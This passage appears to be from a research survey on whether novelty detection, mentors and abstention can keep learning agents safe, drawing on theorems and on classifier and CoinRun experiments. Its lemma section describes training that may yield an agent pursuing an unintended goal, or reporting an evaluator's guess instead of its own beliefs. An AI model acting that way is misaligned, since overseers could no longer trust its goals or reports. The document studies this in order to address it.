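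One remedy is to divide the density by the density of a background distribution, which represents what anomalies might look like. Changing the description multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the factor cancels. If the background for the tiles is an even spread of side lengths, its density is 1 for both tiles when they are described by side length, and 2.5 for A and 0.625 for B when they are described by area. The ratio is 0.7 for A and 1.3 for B in either description. Zhang and Wischik argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that such ratios are a principled method and not just a fix for density scores. But someone must still choose the background, which means guessing what unseen anomalies will look like.

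### Rejecting inputs with the help of unlabelled ones

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gets a more encouraging result by changing the task. Its algorithm has to avoid mistakes on the inputs it accepts, but it does not have to recognise every novel input. It may examine a batch of the new inputs, without labels, before deciding which to reject.

A learner that sees its test inputs as a batch can reject fewer of them. Suppose it must find an interval on a line, where inputs inside the interval are positive and all others are negative, but all its training examples are negative. The interval could lie in any gap between those examples, so without the batch the learner would have to reject every input that falls in a gap. With the batch, it can reject only the inputs in gaps that contain more than, say, five test inputs, and label the rest negative. The interval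 fits inside a single gap, so the learner makes at most five mistakes on the batch.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, applies this idea to any class C of yes-or-no classifiers with a finite VC dimension d:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Search C for another classifier that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs still accepted.
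3. Reject all inputs on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat until no such classifier disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the test inputs.

The correct rule is in C by assumption, and it agrees with h on the training examples. The algorithm therefore cannot stop while h is still wrong about more than a share ε of the test inputs, because the search in step 2 would find a classifier to reject them with. It also never rejects a training example, which limits how often it rejects new inputs of the same kind.

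Let P be the training distribution and Q any other distribution, and suppose the algorithm has n labelled inputs from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, it accepts and mislabels at most a share 2ε* of inputs from Q, and it rejects at most a share ε* of inputs from P, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

With d = 10, a million inputs of each kind and δ = 1%, ε* is about 3.4%. The algorithm would make mistakes on at most 6.8% of new inputs and reject at most 3.4% of familiar ones. Four times as much data would roughly halve both figures. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a lower limit proportional to √(d/n), so no algorithm can do much better in general. A similar guarantee holds when an attacker who knows h picks the test inputs one by one.

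There is no comparable limit on how many new inputs the algorithm rejects. The share rejected from Q can be as large as the share rejected from P plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If Q doesn't overlap with P, the algorithm may reject all of it, which is safe if rejection is safe but isn't useful.

The guarantee also requires the correct labelling rule to belong to C and to stay the same after training. If even the best classifier in C is wrong on a share η of inputs, no algorithm can guarantee that errors and rejections together fall below a level proportional to √η. If that classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, errors and rejections could therefore total something of the order of 10%. The guarantee also limits only the share of mistakes, so a rare mistake could still be disastrous.

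The need for a batch matters most for agents. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a service could review its images once a day and act on the rejections afterwards, but a robot about to cut something has no such batch. When inputs arrive one at a time, as they do for the "knows what it knows" learners of the previous section, no learner can learn even intervals on a line with both few mistakes and few rejections. An agent in this setting needs some other source of information, such as a person it can ask.

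### Asking for help when a mistake can be permanent

Plaut uses a problem he calls "Heaven or Hell" to explain why agents can't simply learn from their errors. An agent has two possible first actions. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other to a reward of 0 forever. The agent can't tell in advance which is which, and it can't go back. Most learning algorithms with guarantees try every behaviour and rely on being able to recover, so they offer no protection here.

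Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell studied agents that can ask a mentor for help in two 2025 papers, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* and, with Juan Liévano-Karim, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. The second paper's guarantee covers any Markov decision process, a standard model in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. The agent gets no resets, and some of its actions may be irreversible.

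The agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm. When its current state is too unlike anything it has experienced, it asks, and the mentor demonstrates what to do in that state. The theorem limits two quantities over T steps. One is the number of questions. The other is the regret, which is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's. Both grow more slowly than T, so that

regret / T → 0 and questions / T → 0 as T grows.

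For example, an agent might ask 1,000 questions over a million steps and 10,000 over 100 million, so its rate of asking falls from 0.1% to 0.01%. When mistakes are permanent, the agent can meet the limit on regret only if its chance of making one shrinks towards zero as T grows. An agent with a 1% chance of choosing Hell at the start would lose 1% of the total reward on average, however long it ran.

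The result depends on an assumption called local generalization. The distance between two states measures how different they are, and what the agent learns in one state carries over to nearby states, less reliably as the distance grows. In a simple version, if the mentor demonstrates an action in state s′ and the agent copies it in state s, the agent loses at most L times the distance between s and s′. With L = 2 and a distance of 0.05, the agent would lose at most 0.1. The assumption fails if two states are almost identical but require opposite actions.

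The agent must also compute these distances perfectly, which Plaut calls unrealistic. Small error rates matter a great deal when one mistake can be permanent. Suppose an agent meets 100 new states in which acting without help would cause irreparable harm, and its detector independently recognises each as new with 95% probability. The chance that it recognises all 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

The theorem assumes that the mentor is available whenever the agent asks and that the agent can wait for the answer. It also assumes that the behaviour to be learned is simple enough in a technical sense, such as having a finite VC dimension or a finite Littlestone dimension. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best learner by choosing inputs one at a time. The theorem compares the agent only with the mentor, so an agent that copies a disastrous choice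 by the mentor still satisfies the guarantee.

### How many questions?

An agent whose rate of asking falls to zero can still ask an enormous number of questions. Suppose each state consists of several measurements between 0 and 1, and the agent divides the range of each into tenths. It asks once in each cell of the resulting grid and reuses the answer throughout that cell. With two measurements there are 10² = 100 cells, so 100 questions are enough. With ten measurements there are 10¹⁰ cells, and a mentor answering one question per second would need more than 300 years to answer all 10 billion.

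The real count could be even higher, because a cell with the same side length is wider from corner to corner in more dimensions. Its opposite corners are about 0.14 apart in two dimensions and 0.32 apart in ten. To keep them equally close, the agent would need smaller cells and would have to ask more questions.

The theorem avoids part of this growth by assuming that the mentor's behaviour is learnable. Suppose the mentor stops a machine whenever a weighted sum of ten measurements exceeds some limit. The class of such rules has a VC dimension of 11, so the difficulty of learning the rule grows linearly with the number of measurements, not exponentially. The agent can then work out the right action in many cells without asking the mentor in each one.

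However, the protection against permanent mistakes comes from asking in unfamiliar states, and the number of these questions can grow in the same way. An agent that asks whenever it is further than a fixed distance from every state it knows may need at least one question in almost every region it visits. The fraction of steps at which it asks can still fall to zero over a long enough run. For example, ten billion questions are a tiny fraction of 10¹⁵ steps, but an agent that runs for only a billion steps might ask at every one.

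How bad this is depends on how the states vary. If the ten measurements always rise and fall together in a way that two numbers can describe, the agent will visit far fewer than 10 billion cells, perhaps a few hundred. Many real data sets have some structure like this. But an unfamiliar situation may break the usual pattern and take the agent into cells it has never visited.

### Abstaining without a mentor

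Sarah Liaw and Plaut removed the mentor in *Learning When Not to Learn* (2026). At each step, their agent either commits to the policy it learned in training or abstains and follows a safe fallback. Abstaining always earns a reward of 0. Committing may earn a positive reward or a very negative one, and an agent that abstains doesn't find out what committing would have earned.

Instead of a mentor's answers, the agent relies on a limit to how suddenly rewards can change. One point, the origin, represents a completely familiar state, and the distance x from it measures how unfamiliar a state is. Committing at the origin earns a positive reward, and rewards are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that they change by at most a constant L per unit of distance. If the reward at the origin is 1 and L is 2, then committing at distance x earns at least

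1 − 2x.

This is 0.5 at a distance of 0.25, −1 at a distance of 1, and −19 at a distance of 10. The agent can therefore run some experiments near the origin without losing much. If it needed 20 attempts to judge a region at distance 1, it would lose at most 20 in total, which is small when spread over a million steps. With the same number of attempts at distance 10, it could lose 380.

The algorithm divides the space into bins. In bins close enough to the origin, the agent commits until it has good evidence that the reward there is negative. In bins further away it always abstains, even though committing in some of them would be harmless. The agent explores within a larger radius when it expects to take more steps, because a longer run gives it more time to use what it learns. Liaw and Plaut proved that the agent's regret, this time measured against the best possible policy, grows more slowly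 than the number of steps.

The agent gathers evidence separately for each bin, and the number of bins within a given radius rises exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the evidence this algorithm needs also grows with dimension. The agent has nobody to ask, so it has to take risks to get this evidence. "Safe to explore" here means that the agent can make mistakes, but they are tolerable.

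The theorem also assumes that the states are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The agent's actions then have no effect on what happens next, so a mistake can cause a large loss at one step but cannot lead to Hell. The theorem further assumes a fallback that is harmless in every state, however strange. Plaut believes the similarity assumptions behind both theorems are justified in many contexts, though probably not in all.

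### Training that leaves the goal undecided

Both guarantees concern an agent that asks or abstains as its designers intended. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a lemma about whether training reliably produces an agent with the intended goal.

Let U be the developers' objective and V another objective. Training is ambiguous between U and V if exactly the same policies are optimal for both on every training distribution. V diverges substantially from U if, on some other distribution, every policy that is optimal for V performs very poorly on U. The lemma applies to a training method that may produce any agent that behaves optimally on the training distributions. If training is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent V, this method may produce an agent that skilfully pursues V on new distributions.

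An agent that pursues V outside training still behaves optimally by the standard of U in training, so the method does not exclude it. The vase on the coffee counter was a simple example of this. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the model may learn to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer would say. The two goals would give different answers on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

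The lemma proves that such an agent is possible but doesn't give a probability for it. It also doesn't cover methods that favour some of the equally successful agents over others. Friedl and colleagues suggest that developers might do this with feedback based on a model's internal workings.

The lemma partly supports novelty detection, because it implies that the wrong goal causes trouble only on distributions outside training, as the safety argument assumes. But a new distribution need not contain inputs that look new. Code with a subtle fault may resemble the training examples in every respect that a detector measures, because the change is in whether the engineer's judgement is correct.

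A related theorem concerns agents that answer questions about their environment. Suppose an evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess, which is always right in training but would be wrong in some other conditions. A training method that doesn't favor any one of several equally capable agents may then produce one that predicts the evaluator's guess instead of reporting its own beliefs. The same problem seems likely to arise when developers ask an agent whether a situation is unfamiliar to it, because they usually can't check that answer directly either.

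### Which premises have support

The first premise, that the system behaves acceptably on familiar inputs, has the strongest support. Ordinary learning theory supports it when the labels are correct and the right rule is among those the system can learn. Goldwasser and colleagues show that their method can limit errors on familiar and new inputs at the same time. Liaw and Plaut instead assume that the system performs well when an input is fully familiar.

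The theorems on asking and abstaining are not independent evidence for the second premise, that dangerous inputs are unfamiliar, because they assume a version of it. Their assumptions about similarity imply that a state very close to a well-understood one cannot be much more dangerous. Anyone who doubts the premise because a near miss closely resembles a crash has the same reason to doubt local generalization.

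The third premise, that a detector can recognise dangerous inputs, holds if there are enough data and either novel inputs are separated from familiar ones by a known distance or input densities change gradually. It fails in general if novel and familiar inputs overlap in the features the detector uses. With a batch of unlabelled inputs, a system can limit its mistakes without recognising every novel input, provided the correct rule is learnable and has not changed.

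The fourth premise requires a response that is both safe and practical. The theorems assume safety by assuming a competent mentor or a harmless fallback. They mainly show that, with exact distances and the right kind of similarity, an agent can do nearly as well per step as its mentor, or as the best policy, while the share of steps on which it needs a mentor falls towards zero. In spaces with many independent dimensions, this may take longer than any real system will run.

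## Experiments on classifiers: does rejecting unfamiliar inputs remove the errors?

The theorems don't establish how often real systems fail on familiar inputs or handle unfamiliar ones correctly. Image classifiers are well suited to measuring this because researchers have the correct labels and can count the errors of each kind. Guérin and colleagues counted them and asked how many would remain if a novelty detector worked perfectly. Later studies have examined how close real detectors come to perfect detection, and whether engineers should aim for it.

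### Novelty and error

Guérin and colleagues define the scope of a classifier f as the set of inputs it labels correctly. If Ω(x) is the correct label for an input x, the scope is

D = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}.

An ideal safety monitor would reject every input outside the classifier's scope, while an ideal novelty detector would reject every input outside the training distribution. Replacing the classifier with a better or worse one trained on the same data changes the scope but not the training distribution.

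The two ideals differ on two groups of inputs. The first is familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong, such as an ordinary photograph of a truck that it labels as a plane. A novelty detector accepts these, which makes the system less safe. The second is unfamiliar inputs that the classifier gets right, such as a very bright photograph of a cat that it still labels as a cat. A novelty detector rejects these, which makes the system less useful. The second group is empty when the unfamiliar inputs are new kinds of objects, because none of the classifier's labels is correct for them.

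The boundary of the training distribution is also unclear. Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of small photographs in steps. A classifier that labelled 93.7% of the originals correctly got 80.4% right at the first step, 55.2% at the second and 37.9% at the third. If engineers rejected the photographs at the first step as unfamiliar, they would discard a set that the classifier labels correctly about four times in five. Guérin and colleagues conclude that novelty is a stand-in for error, and that researchers who have labelled test data should score monitors on how well they detect the classifier's errors.

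### A perfect detector still misses errors

For their main experiment, they used three sets of familiar images, two of small photographs and one of house numbers. They paired each with nine unfamiliar sets: three of new kinds of objects, three of images they had brightened, blurred or pixelated, and three of adversarial images. This gave 27 data sets, and they used two network architectures with each, for a total of 54 test cases.

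The researchers knew where every image came from, so they could simulate a perfect novelty detector, which flagged all the unfamiliar images and none of the familiar ones. In the 18 cases with new objects, its median recall for the classifier's errors was below 93%, so it missed more than 7% of the errors in at least half of these cases. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were altered or adversarial, and it rejected many images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

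The 7% figure depends on the mixture of images in the test. Suppose a classifier with 93.7% accuracy labels 10,000 familiar images and makes 630 errors. It also labels 10,000 images of new objects, which it must get wrong. A perfect novelty detector catches 10,000 of the 10,630 errors, or 94%. If only 1,000 images show new objects, it catches 1,000 of 1,630, or 61%. A system that rarely receives images of new objects could therefore miss a much larger share of its errors than the experiment suggests.

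Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the ranking depended on the goal. A method called Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the activations of the training images, had the highest recall for errors but did not stand out at finding unfamiliar images. They improved a simple version of it by leaving out the training images that the classifier got wrong. One network got only 127 of 50,000 training images wrong, but those images stretched the boxes. Leaving such images out raised average recall for errors from 75% to 77%, while the share of rejected images that were errors stayed at about 68%.

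### What happens when the classifier improves

How much a perfect detector helps depends on the classifier. Suppose, for example, that the classifier receives 9,000 familiar inputs and 1,000 unfamiliar ones, and the detector rejects exactly the unfamiliar ones.

| Error rate, familiar | Error rate, unfamiliar | All errors | Errors removed | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 1,050 | 600 | 400 |
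| 0.5% | 60% | 645 | 600 | 400 |
| 0.5% | 6% | 105 | 60 | 940 |

The first classifier makes 450 errors on familiar inputs and 600 on unfamiliar ones, so the detector removes 57% of the total. If developers improve the classifier only on familiar inputs, the detector removes 93% of the new, smaller total. Novelty detection works best in this case because nearly all the remaining errors are on unfamiliar inputs.

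If the classifier also makes a tenth as many errors on unfamiliar inputs, the detector again removes 57% of the errors, but 940 of its 1,000 rejections are now correct answers. An unfamiliar input is still twelve times as likely to cause an error as a familiar one, as it was for the first classifier. However, better generalization has made novelty a weaker sign of error, even with a perfect detector, because the chance that a rejected answer was wrong has fallen from 60% to 6%.

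Whether the detector is still worth using depends on how harmful declining is compared with making an error. By Chow's rule, if declining is a tenth as harmful as an error, the system should decline the unfamiliar inputs when it would get 60% of them wrong and answer them when it would get only 6% wrong. If declining is a hundredth as harmful, it should decline in both cases. A detector can therefore remain useful for high-stakes work after the classifier improves, provided people can handle all the rejected inputs.

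### Why a cat-and-dog classifier may miss an airplane

Real detectors are far from perfect. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Yucen Lily Li and colleagues argue that we should expect this of detectors that rely on a trained classifier, because the classifier's features may not separate familiar inputs from new ones. If an airplane has some of the features that a cat-and-dog classifier uses to recognise dogs, the classifier may confidently label it a dog. A distance score will then miss the airplane because its features are typical of dogs, and a confidence score will miss it because the classifier rates "dog" as much more likely than "cat".

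To test this, they trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with about 95% accuracy, and then gave it images of dogs. The network's activations for dogs overlapped almost completely with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

They also estimated how well any score based on a network's final features could do. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which gave it information that engineers don't have before deployment. Even this classifier could not fully separate familiar images from the harder unfamiliar ones. In another test, they chose the features that worked best for one unfamiliar data set and computed the Mahalanobis distance from those alone. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points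 on average, but features chosen for one data set worked worse on others.

Familiar photographs that contain several objects often produce uncertain labels, and confidence scores separated them from new objects with an AUROC of only about 60%. Pictures of striped textures, which were new to the networks, received confidence scores as high as those of ordinary photographs. Across 14 networks, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

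The same happened with text. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted as familiar more than 95% of the examples from a different collection of sentence pairs. The model clearly failed to detect the novelty, but this may not matter much for safety, because the examples involve the same kind of question and the model may have answered many of them correctly.

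### Attempts at repair

Yucen Li and colleagues tested several common remedies. Combining distance with confidence helped some networks detect unfamiliar textures but gave no clear advantage on two other data sets. Larger networks with more varied training data did better, because they learned more features that might separate familiar images from new ones. But on a difficult test, even the features of a very large network trained on internet-scale data limited AUROC to less than 95% of its maximum.

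Outlier exposure trains a classifier to be uncertain about a collection of unfamiliar images. It improved detection of most kinds of new objects, but not of handwritten digits, which looked very different from the training outliers. It also reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on images of familiar objects that had changed in appearance.

Developers can instead add a class for "anything else". The researchers trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans in that class, since they resemble cups, but it had trouble with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. This method needs examples similar to the inputs that will appear later, which engineers often can't predict.

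The uncertainty that ensembles and Bayesian methods measure shrinks as a model gets more familiar data, even if the data contain no examples of an unfamiliar class, such as airplanes. In an experiment with a Bayesian final layer, the model got worse at detecting unfamiliar images as its training set grew. Modeling the familiar data better did not reliably help either. One such model got better at detecting novelty when the researchers deliberately made it fit its data less well.

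They advise developers to decide whether a system should detect a change or handle it. A scanner at a new hospital may produce slightly different images, and doctors would usually prefer a classifier that still works to one that flags every scan. Many network designs and training methods aim to keep the output the same under such changes. If they succeed, the output can't also be a good way to detect the change.

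### Separate detectors for novelty and error

Defenders of novelty detection can answer that it should not be judged only by how well it finds errors. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 networks of the same design, each trained differently on the same photographs. They wanted a detector to recognise unfamiliar inputs whether or not the network classified familiar ones correctly.

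GRAM, a detector based on statistics of the activations in several layers, came close to this ideal. Its AUROC for separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones was about 90%, whether or not the classifier had labelled the familiar ones correctly. Its AUROC for separating correct from incorrect labels on familiar images was 50%, the same as guessing. The maximum softmax probability scored 85% at finding those errors, but it often confused hard familiar images with unfamiliar ones. Its AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images was 91% against correctly labelled familiar images and 68% against mislabelled ones.

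This supports measuring novelty and error separately. It also means that a good novelty detector may provide no protection against errors on familiar inputs. A more accurate classifier does not always make novelty easier to detect. In the same experiments, average detection improved with accuracy up to the 76% that standard training achieved, then declined slightly, though the decline was pronounced for some detectors. Some methods that increase accuracy compress the network's activations, so the activations for familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more.

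In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) accept an answer only if a novelty score and a confidence score both pass their thresholds. They count an accepted answer as a failure if it is wrong about a familiar image or if the image shows a new object. In one test, where the new objects were very different from the familiar ones, 36.8% of accepted answers were failures with confidence alone, 54.9% with a GRAM-type novelty score alone, and 31.3% with both, averaged over lenient and strict thresholds. When the new objects resembled familiar ones, adding the novelty score to confidence only reduced the failure rate from 20.3% to 20.1%.

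These results use the best pair of thresholds for each test, which engineers would not know in advance. Li, Sha and colleagues also chose thresholds on one set of unfamiliar photographs and applied them to handwritten digits, using a different novelty score. On a 100-point measure that rewards accepting correct answers and rejecting everything else, confidence alone scored 24.4, novelty alone 24.9 and both together 26.0. The combination would have scored 31.9 with thresholds chosen in hindsight. Combining them still helped, but much of the possible benefit depended on knowing what the new inputs would look like.

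### Medical images

A medical classifier may work at one hospital and fail at another without visible warning, so medical researchers have a practical reason to compare novelty detection with error detection. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) compared nine scores on several kinds of medical images. None consistently beat a simple softmax score at finding errors, and better reliability on unfamiliar inputs did not necessarily help find errors on familiar ones. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2023) also found a simple softmax score best overall when it tested different sources of failure together. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which novelty detection methods did relatively poorly at detecting errors.

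When networks outline organs and tumours in medical scans, rejecting unfamiliar scans would also discard some good outlines and miss some errors. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) found that networks usually did worse on scans from a changed distribution but still outlined some of them well. The networks also failed on several familiar scans, especially of kidney tumours and Covid patients.

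Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, constructed a change that a detector could find but that could not affect the classifier's answers. Let h be the activations in the last layer before the output, and let the outputs be z = Wh + b, where W and b are fixed. If a change δ satisfies Wδ = 0, then

W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b.

For example, if an output adds two activations, raising one by 3 and lowering the other by 3 leaves the output unchanged. The chest X-ray networks had 1,024 activations in this layer, which could change in 1,013 independent directions without affecting any output. An alarm that compared activations across batches of 200 images went off for all six changes of this kind, while an alarm on the outputs went off for none.

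They then altered the X-rays themselves in 30 ways, such as adding blur or noise. The activation alarm detected 97% of these changes and the output alarm 52%. Signals from the outputs better predicted how much the classifier's probabilities would worsen. But a signal from the activations best predicted how much worse the classifier would become at ranking patients, so neither type of monitor reliably predicted every kind of harm.

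Results from real hospitals are similarly mixed. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two classifiers on X-rays from one American centre and tested them at that centre, at Stanford and in Hanoi. When one of the classifiers reported a disease, it was wrong 64% of the time at the familiar centre, 47% at Stanford and 57% in Hanoi. The rate may be higher at the familiar centre partly because its labels came from written reports, while groups of radiologists agreed the labels at the other sites. Moving to new hospitals did cause some serious failures. At Stanford, the same classifier found fewer than 1% of edema cases (excess fluid in the lungs), compared with 42% at the familiar centre.

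Chapagai and colleagues found that the distance between a classifier's output and its decision threshold was usually the best single sign of error. In Hanoi, keeping only the half of the positive findings with the largest distances reduced the share that were wrong from 57% to 42%. Doctors would have fewer false findings to check, but they would also lose the correct findings in the discarded half.

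## Experiments on game-playing agents that learn the wrong goal

An agent that has learned the wrong goal can do more damage than a classifier that gives a wrong label, because it may keep pursuing that goal skilfully. Researchers have studied this failure, called goal misgeneralization, mostly in simple games, where they can change one feature of the world and measure the effect. In the best-known case, the change is very small, which makes it a hard test for a novelty detector.

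### A coin in a new place

CoinRun is a platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and runs and jumps past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't simply memorise a route. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that actions leading to reward become more likely. In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin.

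An agent that has learned to move right instead of to get the coin still collects some coins by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a similar agent and tested it on 50,000 levels where the coin had been moved. It got the coin in 59.1% of them, while a program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.5%. The researchers think the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid hazards. In one level, the coin was in view behind the agent, which kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

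The goals "go right" and "go to the wall" both fit the training levels. To test which one the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues built an end wall that it could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times, and each time it went through and continued to the right. The researchers also examined the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward. Its estimates were highest at the wall, and across 950 images they did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible.

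Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, distinguish learning the wrong goal from losing skill. In one of their examples, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck and did little. When they instead gave it a partner that always took a wrong order, it followed that partner expertly and collected repeated penalties, scoring lower than if it had done nothing. It did this even though its observations included its past rewards.

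### Why the screen still looks familiar

When the coin in CoinRun is moved, the walls, monsters, backgrounds and the coin itself still look as they did in training. Only the coin's position is new, and the coin takes up very little of the image. If it were 4 pixels across in a 64 by 64 pixel image, it would cover at most 16 of the 4,096 pixels, or 0.4%. An ordinary change of background could alter far more.

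The agent can encounter two situations that never occurred in training, a coin in the middle of a level and an end wall with no coin beside it. A detector that reacts to the misplaced coin can trigger a request for help in time, but if it reacts only to the wall without a coin, the agent has already run past the coin.

### Asking for one move at a time

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether an agent could overcome goal misgeneralization by asking for help. They trained one agent on levels with the coin at the end, and a second, expert agent on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played the random-coin levels. Whenever this agent's uncertainty or novelty score crossed a threshold, the expert chose the action for that time step only. The researchers ran each experiment on 1,000 generated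 levels and compared methods at equal rates of asking for help.

Five methods used the agent's own uncertainty about what to do. The agent asked for help if one of the following crossed a threshold:

- the highest probability was low
- the highest logit (an action's raw score before softmax) was low
- the probability of the action it had picked was low
- the logit of that action was low
- the entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, was high.

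All five did better than no help, with no significant difference between them. But the agent asked for help mostly at the right-hand wall and rarely when it met the coin. The overall rate of asking also suggests that the agent was hardly more uncertain on the new levels than in training. Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds using training levels, so a threshold at the 20th percentile would trigger on 20% of time steps in those levels. Each threshold triggered at almost exactly the same rate on the new levels.

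They then tried Deep SVDD, the one-class method that learns a small sphere around normal data. One version used the raw images and another the agent's internal features, which are the activations in the layer before its output. The image version barely improved on the uncertainty methods. The feature version did clearly better, and with it the agent asked for help throughout the level, but the researchers found no link between these requests and the appearance of the coin.

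Neither version clearly beat an agent that asked for help at random, with a fixed probability at every time step. The random agent significantly outperformed the five uncertainty methods and did about as well as Deep SVDD. Trinh and colleagues suspect that it did well because it asked earlier. For instance, an agent with a 10% chance of asking at each step has an 88% chance of asking at least once in its first 20 steps, perhaps before it has passed the coin. Much of the benefit in these experiments may therefore have come from extra help early in the level rather than from recognising anything new.

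### What the agent's features leave out

To get an idea of the best possible result, Trinh and colleagues trained two policies directly on the random-coin levels to choose between the agent's action and the expert's at each step. Developers could not normally do this, because they don't have the new conditions in advance. Both policies did far better than every other method, and better than the expert playing alone.

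The two policies succeeded in different ways:

| What the policy received | Asked with coin visible | Asked with no coin visible |
|---|---|---|
| Raw images | 11.4% of the time | 0% of the time |
| The agent's features | 6.1% of the time | 13.4% of the time |

The policy given raw images learned to request the expert's help with the coin, while the policy given features tended to request help near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be. This was a good strategy for a policy that couldn't detect the coin's location, since the expert would often guide the agent to the right landing place.

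Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin. Representing it would have helped little in training, because a large wall always marked the same spot. The evidence is indirect, since a policy might not use all the information in its input. A more direct test would be to train a classifier to detect from the features alone whether a coin is visible. But in experiments by Langosco and colleagues, the critic's value estimates also did not depend on the coin, which fits the same explanation.

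If the explanation is right, no threshold on these features would solve the problem, because two scenes that differ only in the coin's position would produce nearly the same features and so nearly the same score. The cat-and-dog classifier that confused dogs with cats had a similar weakness, but the omission matters more here because the missing object is the agent's intended goal. A detector that takes raw images at least has the coin in its input. The policy trained on such images shows that this information is usable, although Deep SVDD, which learned only from familiar images, made little use of it.

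### Handing over for the rest of the level

In 2026 Pavel Czempin, Trinh, Plaut and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different rule, under which the expert took over for the rest of the level once the agent asked for help. Plaut summarises the results in his research agenda. He considers this rule more suitable for high-stakes work, where an expert should take charge whenever there is substantial doubt.

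The researchers compared each method with an agent that decided at random, at the start of each level, whether to hand over the whole level. Neither an ensemble of networks nor Deep SVDD beat this baseline. The two best methods were simple. MaxProb asked for help when the agent's highest action probability was low. Heuristic asked with a fixed probability at every time step, which made it essentially the same as the random baseline in the 2024 experiment.

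MaxProb did worse than random asking in 2024 but did well this time, possibly because the expert kept control for longer. An agent that asks for help at the wall and receives only one move to the left can turn around and run back to the wall, whereas an expert that stays in control can go back for the coin.

Heuristic works because time is a clue. If the agent asks with probability q at each step, the chance that it has asked within t steps is

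1 − (1 − q)ᵗ.

With q = 0.5%, the chance that the agent has handed over a level is 22% after 50 steps and 92% after 500. The agent therefore finishes without help most of the levels it can solve quickly, and hands over nearly all the levels where it gets stuck. Plaut compares this to a worker who asks for help after spending a while on a task without solving it.

This makes sense only if the time spent on the wrong goal does no harm. In CoinRun, the agent can stand at the wall for hundreds of steps and the coin will still be there. If touching the wall killed the agent, and it usually got there after 100 steps, then with q = 0.5% it would ask for help in time in only 39% of levels. Raising q to 3% would increase this to 95%, but the agent would then hand over many levels it could have finished alone. Plaut suggests testing a version of the game in which reaching the wrong goal is fatal.

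Such harm can be lasting, as one game in Shah and colleagues' study shows. An agent earned reward for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. As it got better at chopping, it usually cut down every tree, then went a long time with almost no reward before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees could not return once they had all gone, it still destroyed them all, so asking for help only after its rewards stopped would have been too late to save them.

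### Other games and robot tasks

*YRC-Bench* tests the same approach more widely. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, compared 23 methods in 19 environments: three grid puzzles, 11 video games and five simulated robot tasks. The agent could hand control to an expert and take it back. For each step under the expert's control, the score fell by

α × R̄,

where R̄ is the average reward per step when the expert plays alone and α sets the price of help. If the expert earns 10 points in 100 steps, R̄ is 0.1. With α = 0.4, fifty steps of help would then cost 2 points. The researchers tested several values of α, because the cost of an expert's time varies from one use to another.

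Even the most successful methods came first in only three of the 19 environments. Asking at random, with a probability chosen in advance, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Methods based on the agent's action scores significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in ten environments.

Danesh and colleagues also trained policies with access to the expert and the test conditions, as Trinh and colleagues had. In 15 of the 19 environments, these policies did better with raw observations than with only the agent's features or action probabilities, which suggests that the loss of useful information is not limited to CoinRun. The advantage was smaller in the grid puzzles, where the observations are simple and the features probably capture most of what matters.

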